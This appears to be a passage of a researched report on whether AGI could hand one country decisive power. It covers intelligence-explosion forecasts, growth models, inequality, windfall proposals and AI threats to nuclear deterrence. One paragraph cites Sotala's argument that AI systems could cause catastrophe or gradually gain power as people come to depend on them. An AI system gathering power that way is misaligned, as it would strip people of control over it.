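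Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. The AI Futures Project, the group that Kokotajlo and Lifland work with, collected several in its second-quarter update for 2026. In surveys of Anthropic's staff, the typical estimate rose from 1.25 times in September 2025 to 4 times in April 2026. But the September figure came only from heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the AI Futures Project suspects employees overestimate the benefit. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a study that found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo guessed 2 times. All these figures are for coding, so the effect on research as a whole is presumably smaller.

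A software-driven explosion also requires that better algorithms add a great deal to AI's abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that such algorithms have been the main source of growth in those abilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute to train than outsiders had assumed. This makes it more plausible that an AI could improve its successors without waiting for new chip factories. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to find better algorithms.

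Past estimates of the returns to research fall on both sides of the threshold for an intelligence explosion. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated how much software had improved for each doubling of research effort. They found roughly 1.4 doublings of efficiency for computer vision, which is enough for an explosion, and roughly 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, which is not. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, adjusted such figures to fit modern AI in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their central guess was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that fully automating AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one, and a roughly 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

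AI researchers as a group were similarly undecided in a 2023 survey that Grace and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Respondents read an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent put the chance that the argument was broadly correct at 41 to 60 percent, as in earlier surveys going back to 2016.

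### Bottlenecks and diminishing returns

The most practical objection is that AI research involves a lot of waiting. A researcher has an idea, writes the code, runs an experiment on expensive chips and studies the result. If writing code took four-fifths of that time, coding a hundred times faster would speed up the whole process less than fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland made the same point in their original forecast, where a hundredfold speed-up in coding makes algorithms improve only five times as fast.

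They answered that an AI with better research taste learns more from each experiment and so needs fewer of them, and that a company with almost unlimited labour can switch to research that needs more thinking and less compute. There is little evidence for either claim yet, since no company has been in that position. In its November tests, Epoch AI found that the best models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings. Those are failures of taste, though Anthropic's models may do better inside Anthropic, where they work on the most familiar problems.

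The philosopher David Thorstad offers a broader critique in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest cases against an intelligence explosion. He argues that people who predict sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence have given too little reason to expect it. Ideas get harder to find in most fields. A process that depends on many inputs can go no faster than the slowest one allows, and energy and materials are finite. He notes that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear improvement, as in chess.

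Ord's paper contains a reply to the point about chess. Programmers usually measure chess programs by Elo rating, which is a logarithm of playing strength. The programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A straight line on an Elo chart or a curve on some other chart is therefore poor evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

Thorstad's remaining points are harder to dismiss, but a state does not need growth to continue for very long to gain a large lead. In the example above, the leader was briefly five years ahead even though its progress stopped after only six months. An intelligence explosion smaller than the ones philosophers discuss might still alarm a defence ministry.

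Ord raises a different problem for anyone hoping to turn such a lead into power. The standard equation describes growing efficiency, meaning more and more AI labour. Much recent progress has come from training models on tasks with answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming. Most of diplomacy and military strategy lacks such a check, and Ord writes that even with unlimited compute, it is not clear that today's methods would produce AI that excels in areas without one.

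### How the authors changed their forecasts

*AI 2027* depicts events moving faster than its authors expected even in April 2025. They chose 2027 because it seemed the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier forecasting model. *AI Futures Model* (2025) acknowledged that the earlier model had mishandled diminishing returns by assuming, in effect, that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would keep improving twice as fast forever. The earlier model had also ignored the compute that experiments need. Correcting these faults, along with smaller changes, pushed back the median date for fully automated coding by three to five years.

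The new model also made an explosion less certain. Once AI does all the research, its effect on the speed of progress could double repeatedly. In the old model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before. In the median case of the new model, each takes 20 percent longer than the last if better research taste alone drives the doublings. The doublings got faster in 38 percent of simulations. Additional chips can still bring AI to superintelligence, and after adjusting for what the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 60 percent chance that superintelligence would follow automated coding within three years and a 30 percent chance that it would do so within one.

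Since then the forecasts have moved part of the way back. By spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In their second-quarter update, he and his colleagues judged that AI had been progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. They also accounted for the time needed to train each new model, much as Ord recommends, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in their forecast.

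Their record on geopolitics is mixed. They had put China about six months behind, and when they checked in 2026 they found a gap of about seven months. But they had also predicted that by mid-2026 Beijing would be merging its AI companies into one national project, and they saw no sign of that. Kokotajlo no longer expects any company to have a lead as large as OpenBrain's. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variant of the original story, two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain.

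For a country trying to catch up, the length of the takeoff matters more than the exact year AGI arrives. A rival seven months behind has little hope if the takeoff lasts three months. If it lasts three years, the rival will be going through the same takeoff for most of that time and will have several chances to steal a model or negotiate.

### A decisive lead without an explosion

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one side might come to dominate even if takeoff is slow. Suppose AI gradually makes every kind of technology advance ten times as fast in every country. A state with a one-year lead would then be ahead by what used to be ten years of progress, and its opponents would in effect be fighting with equipment a decade out of date.

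An intelligence explosion widens the leader's advantage only if the follower's lag stays about the same length while progress gets faster. AI that speeds up invention may also speed up copying, by helping engineers work out how a rival's product functions or helping spies break into the rival's networks. If a one-year lag shrank to one month as progress became ten times faster, the leader's advantage would fall from twelve months of ordinary progress to ten.

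Kaj Sotala, a Finnish researcher, reached a similar conclusion about AI systems, rather than states, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018). He argued that they could do catastrophic harm without being able to take over the world, and he called this lesser capability a "major strategic advantage". He also thought AI might gain power slowly, as people chose to give it one useful task after another until they could no longer manage without it.

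A state could come out ahead in much the same way. It would need to be strong enough in one important area, such as breaking into computer networks, for long enough to get what it wanted, even if it were only modestly ahead in everything else.

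## One country outgrowing the rest of the world economy

A country could also come to dominate without attacking or threatening anyone. If its economy grew much faster than the others for long enough, it would eventually produce most of the world's output. Military strength could then be cheap to acquire, since a country with nine-tenths of world output could match everyone else's combined defence budgets while spending only a ninth as large a share of its income as they do.

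### Why AGI might speed up growth

American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. One reason it does not grow faster is that workers are harder to add than machines. A company can build a second factory in a year or two, but it then needs people to run it. If a whole country doubles its machines without adding workers, its output rises by much less than double. AGI would remove that limit because a country could spend part of its output on chips and robots that do people's jobs, then spend part of the extra output on more of them.

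Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put this into a small model. Output Y depends on labour L and capital K:

Y = A L^α K^(1−α)

A is the level of technology, which they hold fixed, and α is 0.7. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 23 percent, while doubling both capital and labour doubles it. With AGI, L includes AI workers, each of which costs c dollars to build. Suppose the country invests a share s of its output and puts a fraction f of that investment into AI workers. Then

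dL/dt = s f Y/c − δL

dK/dt = s (1−f) Y − δK

where δ is the rate at which chips and machines wear out. Labour and capital end up growing at the same steady rate, and so does output. Ignoring wear, that rate is

g = s A f^α (1−f)^(1−α) / c^α

The birth rate no longer affects growth, which now depends on how much the country saves and how much an AI worker costs. Halving that cost raises growth by about 60 percent. Using American figures, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth exceeds 30 percent a year if c, the cost of an AI worker, is below $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output the country saves. They estimate c at about $15,000, from the price of hardware and a guess at how much computation a human brain does. At that price, a country would need to save about 20 percent of its output to grow by 30 percent a year, and that saving rate is normal for Western countries.

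The result depends heavily on the $15,000 figure for the hardware needed to replace a worker. If AI needed ten times as much, the same saving would produce growth of about 6 percent before subtracting wear and tear.

Technology would probably improve too, since AI workers could also do research. Economists estimate that doubling research effort across the American economy yields only about a third of a doubling in productivity, which alone is far too little for the kind of explosion Ord describes. But machines and AI workers would also be increasing in number, so research would only have to make up for any diminishing returns to adding more of them. Erdil and Besiroglu find that growth would then keep accelerating under fairly conservative assumptions. They think there is about an even chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

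Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the same loop in more detail, with limits on energy and extra costs for building too quickly. It treats the world as one economy run by a benevolent planner, so it can show how fast output might grow but not which country would get ahead.

### How quickly a lead adds up

Suppose a country starts with 25 percent of world output, roughly America's share, and everyone else grows by 3 percent a year.

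| Leader's annual growth | Leader's share after 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 33% |
| 10% | 39% | 55% |
| 20% | 61% | 88% |
| 30% | 77% | 97% |

If the country grows 20 percent a year, it passes half of world output in a little over seven years. At 5 percent, a remarkable boom for a rich country, its share barely moves in a decade. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country would have to grow far faster than any rich economy has for a sustained period, while other countries go without that growth for years.

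### Davidson's argument

Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025). He calls his conclusions tentative and does not consider whether other countries would use force to prevent this outcome. He defines AGI as AI and robots that can do both physical and mental work, the most demanding of the four milestones.

His argument starts from accelerating growth. When two economies grow at the same steady rate, the ratio between them never changes. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one and would stay that way. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, the larger country pulls away. In Davidson's illustration, output follows

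Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting size and k is a constant. This makes the growth rate proportional to output, so a country twice as large grows twice as fast. If countries did not trade or copy each other, the largest would eventually account for nearly all of world output.

But countries trade, and trading partners grow more like a single economy. If the United States tried to grow on its own with 25 percent of world output, the other 75 percent could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He thinks AI could raise the United States above that threshold. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (An economy that starts with a quarter of the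 total and grows eightfold relative to the rest ends up with 73 percent.) China could do the same if it led in AI, especially if superintelligence required a huge industrial build-up. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chipmaking machines come from one Dutch company, ASML, and the United States would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could build its own. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. He still thinks a leading country might accept this, or cut its ties gradually, because an economy that doubles every year would soon recover. A country able to give up trade could also demand trade terms that preserved its lead.

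He thinks the strongest objection is that other countries can copy the leader. The leader has to invent each new technology, while the others can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their own AI on the answers that the leader's AI gives to customers. China and Japan grew much faster than the United States for decades partly because they were adopting technology that already existed.

The table above assumes that the followers never match the leader's growth rate. If they instead switch from 3 to 20 percent growth seven months after the leader does, the leader's share rises from 25 to 27 percent and stays there. A two-year delay raises it to 31 percent, and a five-year delay to 42 percent. Accelerating growth would make each month of delay matter more, but a lead like the one American companies have over China's would still have to grow a great deal, or last through several rounds of copying,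 for one country to outgrow the rest of the world economy.

Davidson therefore thinks the leader could probably outgrow the rest only through a large, well-organised effort to stop its technology from spreading. American companies would want to sell AI abroad, so the US government would have to forbid many profitable sales and accept a smaller economy in the short run. Many Americans would also dislike impoverishing friendly democracies. He thinks the most likely version is a group of allies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, thought secrecy would become much easier once AIs did all the research, because no human employees would be left to leak or spy.

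The members of such a bloc would have reason to distrust one another. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control 1 percent of the economy. If 51 of them can band together and outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. He thinks that a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and that a single country would not have this problem because its government could stop half its economy from breaking away.

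Even a successful leader might lose its position once it reached the limits of technology and other countries caught up. Davidson suggests the leader could make its lead permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. This is the most speculative part of his argument, and it depends on other countries not intervening as the leader claims the solar system's resources.

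A single company would find it much harder than a country to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson supposes that one company has a monopoly on the best AI for long enough to acquire $1 trillion of factories and robots, and then has nine more months before competitors catch up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion of productive capital, so the company would have to double its capital every month to overtake it in that time. Davidson expects the first doubling after AGI to take about a year, although he later added that a company might grow much faster if it had already been through an intelligence explosion in software.

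### From 1 percent in ten years to 30 percent a year

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth vary widely. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won a Nobel prize in 2024, estimated that AI would add a total of 1.1 to 1.6 percent to GDP over ten years. At the other extreme, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more, with "quite possibly multiple doublings a year".

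According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu started with one estimate that AI could affect about 20 percent of job tasks in the United States, and another that companies could profitably automate only about 23 percent of those tasks within ten years. That leaves about 5 percent of all tasks. He then assumed that AI saves about a quarter of the labour cost of each one. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so the whole economy saves about 0.7 percent. His paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, gives 0.66 percent as the upper limit for the productivity gain, and GDP rises by somewhat more because companies also invest more. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026) of *Fortune* to expect a similar productivity gain of about 0.55 percent.

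*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses arithmetic similar to Acemoglu's but estimates that productivity would be about 20 percent higher after ten years, some 30 times his figure. The estimate draws on experiments in which people did consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Workers with AI were already 1.81 times as productive as those without it, and each further year of AI progress cut task time by another 8 percent. The paper also assumes that using AI is profitable wherever it is possible.

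Even 20 percent over ten years is less than 2 percent a year, far too little for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Neither calculation includes AI workers that build more AI workers, or AI that invents new technology. Acemoglu estimated the effect of the AI he expects companies to use in the next decade, so his estimate could be right and Erdil and Besiroglu could still be right about AGI.

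Economists disagree about AGI as well. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI specialists and successful forecasters to imagine that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. In this scenario, robots could work in any home or factory, and AI could run a company as well as a good chief executive. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 3.5 percent a year, compared with 2.5 percent otherwise. If America grew at 3.5 percent for 20 years and everyone else at 2.5, its share of world output would rise from 25 to 29 percent. The economists were very unsure, and their typical 80 percent range for growth in 2050 was 1 to 7 percent.

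Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagreed about long-run growth mostly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. News that AI has proved another theorem may therefore do little to resolve the disagreement about growth. A summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, lists the economists' reasons for caution: new technologies have often taken decades to raise productivity, power plants take years to build, and no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The survey ended in February 2026, before much of that year's progress, but those reasons do not depend on how capable AI is.

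### The weakest link

The most developed economic argument for slow growth is that the tasks AI cannot do will limit output. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the economy as a chain of tasks that are all necessary. Even if a car factory gets its design and accounting for free, it still needs someone to fit the doors, and it can't make more cars than that person can finish.

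In a simple version of their model, making some tasks unlimited and free raises output by an amount that depends on those tasks' share of the economy. If their share is 2 percent, output rises by 2 percent. If it is 50 percent, output doubles, and if it is 90 percent, output rises tenfold. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a talk given in May, Jones (2026) applied this to software. Software is about 2 percent of American GDP, so an infinite supply of it would make Americans about 2 percent richer.

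Weak links do not rule out rapid growth. If AI made half of all work free within ten years, output would double, which amounts to growth of 7 percent a year. If it did the same for 90 percent of work within twenty years, output would rise tenfold, and growth would average 12 percent a year. Growth therefore depends heavily on how soon AI can do the tasks that are hardest to automate, many of which are physical.

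In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth in the United States reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if automation continues at its historical pace. If every industry automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth becomes explosive, and in theory income becomes infinite around 2060. Even then, growth reaches only about 13 percent by 2040. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who heard Jones speak, replied in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because automation will come sooner.

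Jones and Tonetti's historical estimates support the optimists more than the paper's forecasts do. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machines improve faster than people, so the economy gains each time a machine takes over a task. A country that automated tasks much faster than the others would gain a great deal, as long as it could automate the last few too.

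### Adoption

An invention makes a country richer only when people use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products, and changing how companies and institutions work. They expect the last of these to take decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because they first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine. Hospitals, banks and courts also have good reasons to test a new system before they trust it.

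An AGI that could do everything a person can would shorten some of these delays. A company could hire AI workers as it hires people now, without redesigning its jobs around them. New companies could start with hardly any human staff and take business from slower ones. But licensing boards would not meet more often because of AGI, and power stations would still take time to build.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries rose in past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economies, and that leading in the newest industry mattered less. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook Britain because it had enough mechanical engineers to use machine tools in many industries. In the 1980s Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics,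 and many Americans expected it to become the leading economic power, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead.

Ding's conclusion matches the one Mitre drew from Horowitz's work on military innovation. But all of Ding's cases unfolded over decades, which gave quicker adopters time to overtake the inventors. If a country that invented AGI doubled its economy every two years, it might get too far ahead for others to catch up. But its economy would grow that fast only if the country were also very good at adopting AGI.

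In 2026 American companies were still in the early stages of adopting AI. Fortune (2026) reported that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson saw the start of a "harvest phase", in which earlier investments in AI begin to raise measured output, though he wanted to see several more periods of growth to be sure. He found a small group of companies that used AI agents to do whole jobs in hours, while many others hardly used AI at all.

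### Bottlenecks and foreign suppliers

Korinek and Suh (2024) show in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* that growth may slow and eventually stop if production needs a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that such limits exist, but argue that nobody has shown how soon they would constrain growth, and that an economy might grow many times larger first.

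The balance of power also depends on who owns the scarce resources. Jones points out that weak links earn high returns because everyone needs them. If AGI made design and programming almost free, chipmaking machines, electricity, copper and skilled manual labor would be scarce, and much of the gain would go to the countries that had them. An American AGI could make the Netherlands, which sells chipmaking machines, and Chile, which sells copper, very rich, at least until the AGI found substitutes for those products.

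Davidson also argues that because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, American AI companies would earn the most by working with them. For example, an American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If several American companies competed to provide this help, the factory's owners might keep most of the profit.

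### Countries with AGI and countries without it

Negele and colleagues describe a possible world of "AGI-makers and AGI-takers". A maker could decide which countries used its systems and on what terms, much as a gas exporter can threaten to close a pipeline. A country whose hospitals, tax office and factories all ran on foreign AI would find it hard to oppose the supplier on anything important. Europe risks ending up in this position. Negele and colleagues estimate it has about 5 percent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and its best companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders.

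Buyers would be safer with several suppliers than with one. If American and Chinese companies sold systems of similar quality, a country that the United States cut off could buy from China, and each supplier would have a reason to offer decent terms. A country that had its own chips and had downloaded the weights of a good model could keep running it whatever the supplier decided.

Many poor countries have grown richer by offering cheap labour to foreign manufacturers. Karger and colleagues cite an argument by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI weakens this route out of poverty and concentrates profits in the most advanced economies. If a robot cost less than a factory worker in Bangladesh, there would be no reason to build the factory there. Such a country would lose from AGI even if it could buy all the AI it wanted.

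### Capital and labour

Within the leading country, the gain would not automatically go to the public or even to the state. Korinek and Suh model a race between automation, which makes human labour less scarce, and investment, which makes the remaining human jobs more productive. Wages rise while automation is limited. If automation outpaces investment, wages can fall sharply well before machines can do everything, and later recover. With full automation they collapse, because nobody will pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same work. In the scenario where AI can do every task within five years, wages collapse even though output grows about ten times as fast as usual.

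The income would go to whoever owned the machines. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, economists expected that if AI progressed very rapidly, the richest tenth of American households would own 80 percent of the country's wealth by 2050, a level last seen in 1939. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to drop from about 62 to 55 percent, and attributed about half of that drop, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

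Governments could lose revenue even as their economies grew. Many tax wages heavily and let companies deduct the cost of machines, so replacing a worker with AI can reduce tax revenue. A state that did not change its tax system might have the largest economy in history and still struggle to pay for its army. But Jones argues that GDP would be incredibly high in a world where AI has changed everything, so there would be far more to redistribute, though whether the owners would agree to that is a political question.

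### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and several colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever reached a substantial fraction of world output. The share would rise in steps, as with income tax. A company might owe nothing on profits below 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent on profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, and 20 percent on anything above that. At those rates, if the world produced $100 trillion a year, a company that made a $2 trillion profit would owe $209 billion.

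The promise costs almost nothing when the company makes it, because such profits are so unlikely. O'Keefe and his colleagues thought companies might sign to win goodwill from the public, governments and their own staff. An early agreement would also be easier to reach, since nobody yet knows who will win.

The clause may be hard to enforce, because a company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to avoid paying, and its government might not let hundreds of billions of dollars go abroad. The clause also counts only profits, and a company that wanted to grow as fast as possible would report very little profit because it would spend its income on more chips and robots. In the growth models, this reinvestment is how a country or company would pull ahead. A critic who writes as Larks argued in 2023 that the clause could make racing worse, because if a chief executive had a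 say in how the company gave away the money, winning would bring control over a vast charitable fund as well as a business.

OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised the rest to its nonprofit parent. When it restructured in 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the company's shares instead. The nonprofit may benefit from the change, but the episode shows how easily a company can renegotiate a promise as large profits become more likely.

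Other proposals rely on governments or shared ownership. The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, is working on ways to spread the gains from AI more widely. In 2021 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested an American fund that would receive 2.5 percent of the value of large companies each year, paid in shares, and distribute money to every adult citizen. Shares avoid the problem of hidden profits because they rise in value when a company reinvests. But a national fund like Altman's would do nothing for people in countries without AGI, who are the most likely to see the windfall as a threat.

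### How a windfall could become destabilising

A country that wants to outgrow the rest has to keep its technology from them, which reveals its plan. If it sells AGI to everyone, its customers grow too and have reason to want it to prosper. If it restricts sales, it loses income and shows the excluded countries that they will become steadily weaker. At 20 percent growth, the leader in the earlier example needed seven years to pass half of world output. Its rivals could calculate this too, and would have most of that time to impose embargoes, form their own bloc or attack. Growth alone breaks no international rule, so they would have no clear line to point to and no obvious moment to stop.

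Sudden job loss could make the leading country harder to deal with. Workers who have lost their bargaining power may turn to politicians who promise to punish foreigners or break up the AI companies, and a government that fears its own citizens may find it difficult to make concessions abroad. Negele and colleagues also warn that people whose labour nobody needs may lose political influence, which would make it easier for a small group to take control. To reduce such dangers, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society, at home and abroad.

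Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could raise wages considerably, but would mean giving up a growing share of output. A government in a race with a rival would hesitate to give up that output, especially if it expected the rival to keep automating at full speed.

The harm from AI may also arrive long before the wealth. Jones argues in the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may speed up its dangers. An economy becomes rich only after AI has taken over nearly all the hard tasks, while an attacker needs to break only one link, such as the financial system. A leading country could therefore spend some years with AI that frightens its rivals and puts its own people out of work, without growing much richer than other countries.

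## Disarming a nuclear-armed rival

North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and a tiny economy, yet the United States does not dare invade it because North Korea might destroy a city in return. That risk would remain even if the US economy were ten times larger. AGI would give one country military dominance over a nuclear-armed rival only if it made the rival's nuclear weapons useless.

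In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would let a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces without suffering significant casualties. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang warn of a similar outcome, which they call a "strategic monopoly".

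James Fearon replies to such claims in detail in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks a rival would have too many ways to keep its weapons safe, even without its own AGI.

### Second-strike capability

A country has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces would survive an attack for it to retaliate. An enemy that struck such a country first would lose its own cities. The size of the arsenal matters much less than whether part of it would survive.

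The United States keeps its weapons in hardened silos, on submarines and on bombers. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks. Britain relies on submarines alone.

Fearon compares war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any American president cares about removing him. This protects a country's survival but not everything it values, so AGI could still help its owner seize a disputed border region from a nuclear power. It could also help its owner defeat a country without nuclear weapons.

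In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026), an interview with two analysts from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Lalwani lists three ways to defeat a second strike. The attacker can destroy all the rival's weapons at once, cut them off from the people who give the orders, or shoot down the missiles after launch.

### Submarines

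Aschenbrenner expects better sensors to locate even the quietest submarines, and Hendrycks and his co-authors write of a "transparent ocean". A submarine makes a little noise, its steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and its wake leaves a faint pattern on the surface that radar satellites might detect. Each signal is very weak, but an AI could combine readings from thousands of sensors and underwater drones to find a submarine that no single instrument would notice. It might also invent better instruments. Pruet and colleagues point out that superconductors make extremely sensitive magnetic detectors but must be kept very cold, and that researchers are using AI to look for ones that work at higher temperatures. As of early 2026, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

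The sea is the main obstacle to finding missile submarines. Radar hardly penetrates it, and low-frequency sound travels far but gets distorted on the way. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had heard the other's vessel.

Navies can also make the search harder. Winter-Levy notes that a country could play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, jam or sabotage the sensors, or keep its submarines in home waters it can guard. Andrew Lim, who has written with Fearon on missile forces, suggested that governments could put submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships cannot follow.

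Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. But if AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster, as Pruet and colleagues imagine, 20 years of progress would take two. Submarines have also been vulnerable before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through a narrow gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic. The US Navy could often track them, though it could not have found all of them at once.

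### Mobile launchers

Finding missile trucks seems better suited to AI. The United States probably collects more satellite images than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of pictures for training a model to recognize them.

An attacker can destroy a mobile launcher without knowing its exact position, because a nuclear weapon destroys everything over a wide area. But it needs to know how far the launcher could have moved since it last appeared in a satellite image. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If AI cut the delay to five minutes, the area would shrink to about 35 square kilometres, one thirty-sixth of the size, though the truck would also keep moving while the attacker's missile was in flight.

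The same geometry helps the defender, because a truck that drives twice as fast can hide in four times the area. Crews can also move at night or under cloud, park in tunnels, hang netting over roads and build decoys. In a crisis, their government could shoot down the satellites. Hardly any of this takes advanced technology. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, thinks AI may help the hider more than the seeker, because it can produce convincing deception on a large scale, and he calls it a "fog of war machine". Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts his work with that of Hendrycks and his co-authors.

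Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that people at war learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect intelligence will lose some of the time. If the driver of a mobile missile launcher chooses his next hiding place by rolling a die, no AI can predict it better than chance, though a satellite may still see him drive there.

Govind Pimpale argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that a large AI lead could end mutual deterrence. The best time to attack might be when nobody expects it because, as Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, most nuclear weapons sit in known places in peacetime. The missiles are in their silos, the bombers on their airfields, and most of the missile trucks and submarines at their bases. The attacker would have to search only for the few submarines at sea.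 This argument is stronger than the one about a transparent ocean because it depends less on new science. But the attacker would still have to find those submarines, and a country that feared such an attack could keep more of its forces on the move.

### Why 99 percent is not enough

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, whatever happens to the others.

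| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% |

Even with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher, which would be extraordinary for any military operation, the attack is more likely than not to leave at least one. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so one that survived might be enough to ruin the attacker.

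The attacker would also have to know which row of the table applied to it. To be 95 percent confident of missing fewer than one launcher in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a failure. It cannot practise on the enemy's real forces, and a simulation would include only the enemy tricks it already knew about. Fearon therefore doubts that even a very capable AGI could reliably estimate the odds. Lalwani asks listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to decide whether to believe this before firing hundreds of nuclear weapons.

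### Command and control

The table assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. If all 100 depended on one network for their orders, an attacker could stop them all by disabling it. Suppose a cyberattack had a 95 percent chance of doing so. Each launcher would face the same risk as in the table's second row, but the chance that none could fire would be 95 percent instead of 0.6 percent. There would be a 5 percent chance that all 100 could fire.

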